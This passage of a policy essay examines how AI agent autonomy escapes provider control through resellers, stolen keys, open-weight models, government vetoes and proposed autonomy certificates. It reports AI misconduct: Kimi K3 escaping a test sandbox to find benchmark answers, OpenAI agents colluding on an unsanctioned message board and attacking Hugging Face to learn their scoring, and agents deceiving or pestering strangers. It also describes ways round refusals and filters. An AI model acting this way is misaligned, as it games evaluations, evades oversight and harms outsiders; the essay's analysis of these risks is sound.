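Unauthorised resellers buy or steal access to a model and sell it on, often to people in countries where the provider doesn't operate. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell Claude in China. Tom's Hardware reported findings by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, that resellers there offered Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Some kept prices low by secretly substituting another model, and some recorded customers' conversations and sold them.

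No one knows the size of this market, but parts of it are large. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on the answers (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also said that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms.

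By September the numbers were much higher. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic was describing its competitors, and some of the increase may reflect better detection. Most of this traffic was meant for training models, so it is weak evidence of how many people were running agents.

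The cases involving agents are smaller but more relevant. An app company in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of dating apps. In two weeks in April, they talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed the profiles were human. The personas worked without supervision and sent about 2.4 million messages. The company got its access through resellers. Claude rarely had grounds to refuse, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The people harmed were strangers to both the app company and Anthropic, as in the Matplotlib case, but there were thousands of them.

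Resale can also hide the provider from the user. Anthropic says that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its customers in ten days and returned the answers as Kimi's. Those customers had chosen Kimi but were unknowingly subject to Anthropic's limits. Anthropic saw only Moonshot's fraudulent accounts and had never agreed to serve the people behind them.

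Some controls still worked. In May, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, even though the request came through an intermediary that hid its users' location. Another researcher, working on bird flu from an unsupported country, could get help only from two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have contributed little beyond clerical work. Among the cases it reported, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models apart from one attempt to copy Fable.

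These are only the cases that Anthropic detected, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. But they fit what one would expect, since a filter on the server can block a request without knowing who sent it.

The same cases also show that a refusal limits users less when they can turn to other models. The intermediary in the virus case began sending biology questions to more permissive models. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, gave up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Fable, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

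Not everyone who uses a reseller is dangerous. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Many customers of resellers probably just want a cheaper model or one they can't buy where they live.

### Stolen access

Some resellers sell access that belongs to somebody else. *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert* (Chavanne, 2026) summarises a study by the security company Okta of data stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of login tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys, though many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon accounts and not specifically for AI. Okta found access being sold at discounts of 70 to 90%. One reseller, which exploited free cloud credits, had nearly 900 active users.

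The owners of the stolen accounts get the bill. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a software architect charged $25,000 and an organisation charged nearly $1 million. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that Google found similar losses, some of more than $100,000 in a day. One service sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

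A stolen API key can harm other people more than the account's owner. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys also power an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums.

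Stolen access especially weakens identity checks, because a check at sign-up doesn't stop a criminal from later using the customer's access key. This helps explain why OpenAI requires individual Daybreak customers to use a physical security key and keeps a list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber.

### Eleven million banned accounts

Providers respond mainly by closing accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), over sixteen times the 690,000 it reported for the same months a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Customers appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those, about 11%, so some of the bans hit legitimate users. The number of mistakes could be higher, because more than 96% of the bans were never appealed.

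The total is a poor measure of how many people Anthropic stopped. It combines every kind of violation, from resale to harassment, and doesn't separate Claude Code from the chatbot. A reseller may also open thousands of accounts and expect to lose most of them. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group.

After the biology case in May, Anthropic banned the intermediary's accounts and worked with other companies to take down its network. The operator was back within days, and meanwhile its customers kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero data retention.

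Bans that come late and don't last reduce harm only slightly. If a reseller runs for three weeks before the provider notices and bans it, then returns three days later, repeated bans would remove an eighth of its operating time and perhaps an eighth of any harm that adds up steadily. They would do almost nothing to prevent harm from an act that has to happen only once. Bans do raise resellers' costs, and Anthropic now asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity before they can continue. Verifying an identity is harder to repeat thousands of times than opening an account.

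### What providers can see and stop

The routes differ in how much the provider can see and in whether closing an account solves the problem.

| Route | What the provider can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own harness | The requests and the account holder, but not whether a person approved an action | Requests that its filters catch, or the whole account |
| Third-party agent on a subscription | The same, and often which harness it is | Use of the subscription, though the agent can move to the API |
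| Customer with zero data retention | Requests as they arrive, with no record to examine later | Requests that its filters catch, or the whole account |
| Approved partner | The partner, and some of its customers' activity | The partner's access, at the expense of all its customers |
| Reseller with fraudulent accounts | The accounts, but not the people behind them | Each account, until the reseller opens another |
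| Stolen key | What looks like a legitimate customer | The key, once somebody notices |

How much escapes therefore depends on the type of control. A default in Claude Code doesn't affect people who use another harness, including many businesses that have never broken a rule. An identity check misses the customers of resellers and thieves. A filter on the server covers all of these people, but it catches only what it can recognise in a single request or conversation.

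Okta saw nearly 900 people at one reseller, close to the 1,000 uncapped users who made a very harmful act more likely than not in the earlier example. If an identity check were the only safeguard, one reseller of that size would be enough to defeat it. If the provider's filters also block the act, its chance stays low even with those 900 people, as long as the filters can detect it. Filters offer little protection against a careless agent working in somebody else's project, because no filter on the server can detect that nobody is checking the results.

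The figures needed to measure how much escapes don't appear to be public. Providers haven't said what share of their agent traffic comes through other companies' harnesses, or how much of it falls under zero data retention. Nobody has a count of the people who use resellers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 11.4 million bans involved resale, how long those accounts had been running, or how many of their owners came back. Even if a provider published all of this, it could count only the resellers it had caught.

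## What escapes through open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, so the company that made it never sees their requests and can't block them. A reseller's customers still reach the model through the provider's servers, where a filter can block their requests.

### What a download removes

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the controls that come with hosting it, because people can copy the files and run them where the developer can't see.

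*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. The provider of a hosted model could respond by changing the model for every user at once. Moonshot had already published K3's weights, so it could improve the next version but not the copies that people had downloaded.

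Defaults also disappear, because they are part of the harness, not the model. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot tested its newest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, mostly inside Claude Code. Someone who uses an open model can therefore still have permission prompts, but no provider can require them.

The model's own training does travel with the weights, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse them after it is downloaded, but not very firmly. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. People with the weights can also train the refusals away. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. That model is old and far smaller than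 K3, so the price today may be quite different. But a safety test of the original model is weak evidence about altered copies, and nobody has to test those before using them.

### Hardware and skill

The best open models are too big for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This saves computation, but the machine still has to store all the parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, many times the memory of a home computer.

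Smaller models need less hardware but perform worse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it.

Mozilla also surveyed about 1,400 developers on the difficulties of using open models. The most common answers were infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and complex deployment (23%). Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it may be inclined to blame the tools rather than the models, but the answers suggest that inconvenience keeps many people on hosted services. These obstacles favor people with money and patience, who may still be careless with an agent.

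### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to count the days between a hosted model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Other leading open models since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind when they came out.

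By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how far open models lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Measuring only on release days would make the lag look shorter. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher,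 so a third of the six-month lag depends on how strict the test is.

A single index can also mislead. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and projected that the gap between open and closed models would close on that date. The title was a joke. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, which had hardly changed over time. Raschka's figures, published on the predicted date, also show a gap.

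Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate of open models' lag may be too low. Labs with hosted models don't always release their best ones, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks, the online analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. An overnight job on somebody's own code is more like a private test than a public one.

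### Long agent tasks

For agents, performance on long tasks is more relevant. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. From METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind the best hosted models, which handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, managed tasks of about 12 hours. An open model at the time would have managed about seven.

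AISI found that open models trail hosted ones by more on long tasks than on short ones. On tests of particular hacking skills, the open model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the best even at its release. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of the task.

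These tests predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that nearly matches the best hosted model on some agent work but scores far lower on other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line jobs, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. On ProgramBench, which requires the model to rebuild a whole program, it scored 31.5, compared with 65.0 for a commercial model, according to the Korean summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026).

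### What a cap buys

A provider that caps a capability keeps it from the public until an open model can match it. On present evidence, that takes between two and seven months for most abilities, and perhaps longer for the most demanding agent work. If Anthropic had capped everything Fable 5.1 could do at its September level, the cap would have been effective for about nine weeks by Raschka's measure. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restriction delays wide access by a few months at most is roughly right.

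A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile. If a new capability would cause 100 harmful incidents a month once anyone could use it, a cap that lasts four months would prevent about 400. What happens afterwards depends on how people use that time. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can fix their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The slow patching that Krikorian described suggests that many defenders won't finish in time.

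Caps may also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation) and can't copy answers that a filter has blocked. In July, The Decoder reasonably suggested this as a reason Kimi K3 did well on standard benchmarks but poorly at exploiting software flaws. By October, Moonshot's own training had greatly improved that skill, so any delay the filters caused was short.

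A cap on autonomy delays users much less than the caps on capability discussed above, because open models can already run unattended. If a hosted provider required a person to approve every command, its customers could get an unsupervised agent the same day from an open model and a permissive harness. They would accept the cap only as long as they valued the provider's better model more than the freedom to run an agent unsupervised.

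### A limit built into Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer can still limit what a model can do before publishing it. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

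It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
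| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The skill seems to come largely from general coding ability, which a developer can't remove without spoiling the product.

This kind of limit has the advantage of being harder to remove than a refusal. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and a user can often talk or train it out of refusing. Moonshot tried to prevent the model from learning the skill, so to add what is missing, a user has to find suitable data and train a very large model on it. Few careless users would do that, though a well-funded attacker might.

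AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's modest aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says the released model, K3.1 Pro, remains behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. This limit rises whenever hosted models improve. It also compares K3.1 Pro with the full hacking abilities of those models, which OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for vetted customers. An open model can therefore stay behind the frontier and still give an unvetted person more hacking ability than they could get before.

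Each open-weight developer also sets its own limits. DeepSeek's model already scored higher than the one Moonshot had restrained, so anyone put off by Moonshot's cuts had an alternative. As with hosted providers, the most permissive open-weight developer largely determines what is available, but unlike a hosted provider, it can't reverse its decision after releasing the weights.

Other developers have delayed release instead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners helped evaluate the model during that time. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious fault in a model, but too short for thousands of organisations to repair their software.

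Neither company appears to have built in a limit on how long the model acts alone. Moonshot's extra training was partly meant to improve K3.1 Pro at long-running agent tasks, according to TechNode. Adding a limit would be hard because a model can't detect whether anyone is reading its output, and customers want agents that finish their tasks.

### Hosting companies as a second checkpoint

Since few people can run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves, most users will probably reach it through a company that hosts it, such as Moonshot or an unrelated business that has downloaded the weights. Like a provider of closed models, the host can filter requests, keep records, close accounts and forbid some uses in its terms, but it can't see whether a person approves the agent's actions.

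The best public figures on open-model traffic come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Mozilla reports that eight of its ten most-used models in August, by amount of text processed, were open-weight, and that DeepSeek overtook Google as the leader by number of requests. The figures exclude everyone who buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so open models' share of the whole market is probably much smaller. They also exclude models run privately, and they don't separate agents from chatbots.

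In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. These figures don't show how many of them ran agents, or on whose computers. Nobody appears to have published a count of agents running on private machines, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. The OpenRouter figures do show that much open-model use passes through companies that could apply limits.

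Some companies that host open-weight models choose not to filter them. Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter on, and on another company's servers, which had no such filter. The results differed considerably, but Agarwal also switched off the model's reasoning in the second set-up, so the difference can't all be attributed to the filter. The audit does confirm that unfiltered hosting is available.

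Model licences give developers some influence over hosts. Kimi K3's licence imposes commercial obligations on certain companies that sell the model as a service, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A similar clause could require hosts to use filters or keep records. To enforce it, the developer would have to identify the hosts that ignored it and sue them, possibly abroad.

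Hosts are therefore a weaker checkpoint than providers. There are more of them, and they sell the same model, so a customer can switch hosts without losing quality. A customer whom every host refuses can rent computers by the hour and load the weights, and the cloud company then doesn't see the requests. Still, each of these steps takes more effort than the one before, which should reduce harms that build up over many acts but does little to prevent harm that takes only one.

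### Whether the worst harms need the strongest models

Those who favour caps can reply that an open model a few months behind may not be capable of the worst harms, and Kimi K3 is good evidence for this. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, measured how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored about 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. TechInformed reports that on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, K3 never gained full control, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

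In the same comparison, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. With standard safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out almost none of the advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's August tests. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so it may be more useful to an unvetted person than a stronger model that refuses.

Open models have also improved since July. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described a report in which GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The danger came from the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, which an open model was strong enough to exploit.

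The reply is strongest for harms just beyond what open models can do, such as some long attacks on well-defended networks. For these harms, capping the best hosted models remains useful as long as providers extend the cap to each new capability, even though each cap eventually expires. The reply hardly applies to an agent that pesters strangers, because open models can easily fix bugs and publish an angry article, as the agent in the Matplotlib case did.

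### When an open model is good enough

Many delegators may soon have no reason to pay for the best models for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. Price already favors them. AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

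When a good substitute is this cheap, a strict cap can do harm by driving people to it. Someone who leaves Claude Code for a bare harness escapes the cap but loses the classifier that would have blocked some dangerous commands. Their new model may also be easier to trick with planted instructions.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose that a cap reduces the harm done by customers who stay by a fraction r, that a share s of customers leave, and that those who leave do m times as much harm as before. Total harm falls only if

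s < r / (r + m − 1).

If the cap halves the harm from customers who stay, and those who leave cause three times as much harm as before, the cap reduces total harm only if fewer than a fifth of customers leave. If those who leave cause the same harm as before (m = 1), the cap helps as long as anyone stays. Nobody has measured r, s or m for coding agents. The customers most likely to leave are probably those who wanted the most autonomy. Many could switch in an afternoon, since half of Mozilla's developers already use both kinds of model.

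Providers can therefore place stricter limits on work that open models do badly. For everyday agents, a check that people hardly notice, such as auto mode's classifier, may prevent more harm than a strict cap, because developers have little reason to switch to an open model to avoid the check.

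## Who can overrule the providers

A government can take over decisions that a provider has taken away from its users. The US government overruled Anthropic's decision to release its two strongest models, and for nearly three weeks in June 2026 nobody could use them as the company had intended. Earlier that year, the government had punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

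On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to submit their most advanced models for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days to examine a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any power to create a licensing system.

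Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to provide it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

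The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, called the facts murky.

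Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tried could do that too, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers, who could have used a model that the letter didn't cover. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results.

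The government let some American organisations return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement restricts ordinary developers too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for tests.

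None of this affected autonomy directly. A developer who lost Fable on 12 June could still leave an agent running overnight on Opus 4.8 with the same permission settings.

### Licensing without a licence

Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the June letter plausible but incomplete. American export controls cover "technology" as well as goods, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. This law fits model weights fairly well but remote use less well, because the weights never leave the provider's servers and export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' access to American online software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

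OpenAI soon changed its plans as well. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) then reported that the White House had begun choosing which organisations could have early access, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases.

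The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to the request, so nobody can know what would have followed a refusal, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished a fuller version of the review framework in August and kept it secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

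A government veto, like a provider's, can reduce the unilateralist's curse. There is a 58% chance that at least one of five providers allows a harmful act worth −1. If one government must also agree, and its errors are independent of the providers' and equally large, the chance that the act goes ahead falls to about 9%. The government would also block a good act worth +1 about one time in six.

Those figures are based on the assumption that mistakes are honest, but secrecy makes it hard to tell a mistake from deliberate favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that lets its own party, but not the other party, use a new model before an election. The Center wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes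 a compromise in which the government would keep the tests classified but publish the thresholds that trigger a review, much as it already publishes the processor speeds that bring a chip under export controls.

### A customer that would not accept a veto

The Pentagon started using a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

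Anthropic argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In a January email, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company based these limits on its understanding of how its models fail and was not trying to second-guess the military. This is the strongest justification a provider can give, because the customer knows more about the operation but less about the model.

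Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. Hegseth said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

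Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk followed in early March. Congress passed the law behind the designation in 2010 with attacks through global technology suppliers in mind. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system.

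In a four-page memo giving the department's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to the Pentagon it looked like having to ask a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

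The Pentagon was objecting to contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer argues that if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses, the military cannot be sure the product will be available when it is needed. The concern is fair, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights. But the concern is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

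The Pentagon did have another provider to turn to, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. An internal memo attributed to Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though Amodei was describing a rival. However effective those safeguards are, Anthropic's refusal could limit only what the military did with Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

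On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, given it no proper chance to respond, and gone beyond what the 2010 law allows. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

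A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia reached the opposite result, voting two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, passed in 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for considering Claude a risk. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Because every large model is unpredictable, that reasoning would make such designations depend largely on which suppliers the government trusts.

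The rulings concern separate laws, and Anthropic's victory in California doesn't cancel the designation that survived in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

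Between February and June, the government acted against Anthropic once for limits it found too strict and once for safeguards it found too weak. These positions can be consistent, since a government may want loose terms for itself and tight ones for everyone else. Government pressure of this kind makes it very expensive for a provider to keep a limit on a powerful customer. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which is far greater pressure than the ordinary commercial incentive to sell longer agent runs.

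### When the provider is also the user

Providers don't have to follow the limits on agent autonomy that they set for their customers. OpenAI requires outside organisations to apply before they can use its most permissive cybersecurity models to test a system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI was both the provider and the delegator, and the attack harmed a company that had no part in the test.

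When the provider is also the user, nobody else has to agree, so in the earlier example the chance that a harmful act worth −1 goes ahead rises from 2.5% to 16%. A provider can set up a separate internal team to approve risky tests, but that team works for the same company and probably shares many of its assumptions.

Outsiders could respond only after the break-in. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and gave METR access to investigate. In October, METR reported that when two outside researchers began testing OpenAI's system for watching its internal agents, the company wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The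 case is at an early stage. If California wins, OpenAI and its rivals will have a stronger reason to be careful, but a lawsuit can't stop an evaluation before it goes wrong.

The government's new review of models doesn't close this gap either, because it comes before a developer shares a model with others, and the developer can run agents internally long before sharing it. The June letter to Anthropic was an exception because it covered foreign employees, and so restricted the provider's own use of its models as well as its customers' use.

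### Certificates from a third party

Feng and colleagues propose giving part of the decision to an independent body, which would issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy an agent may have, given its model, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as Britain's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest starting with no human help and seeing whether the agent reaches a chosen success rate. If it fails, a person helps a little more in each round, first by approving actions, then by giving advice, and so on. The agent's level is determined by the least help it needs to reach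 that rate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

An autonomy certificate would address agents' autonomy directly, which the identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic seldom do. It suits a finished product with a fixed purpose, such as Anthropic's tool for repairing vulnerable code, much better than a general coding agent. A Claude Code user can change the agent's autonomy with a keystroke, so the issuer would have to certify the loosest available setting or require the developer to lock the setting. Developers also often connect new tools to their agents, and each one could invalidate the certificate.

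Another weakness of the proposed test is that it measures how much help an agent needs, not whether somebody should supervise it. An agent that could finish a job alone may still warrant supervision. Feng and colleagues themselves observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to make money can be about as risky as one that needs none. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, so the difference between those two levels may often be small.

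Nobody would need a certificate unless a law, a customer or a website demanded one. A project like Matplotlib could refuse contributions from uncertified agents, but it couldn't stop one from publishing an article on the agent's own blog. If several issuers competed for developers' fees, a developer turned down by one could go to the next, so five issuers with independent errors would be no safer than five providers.

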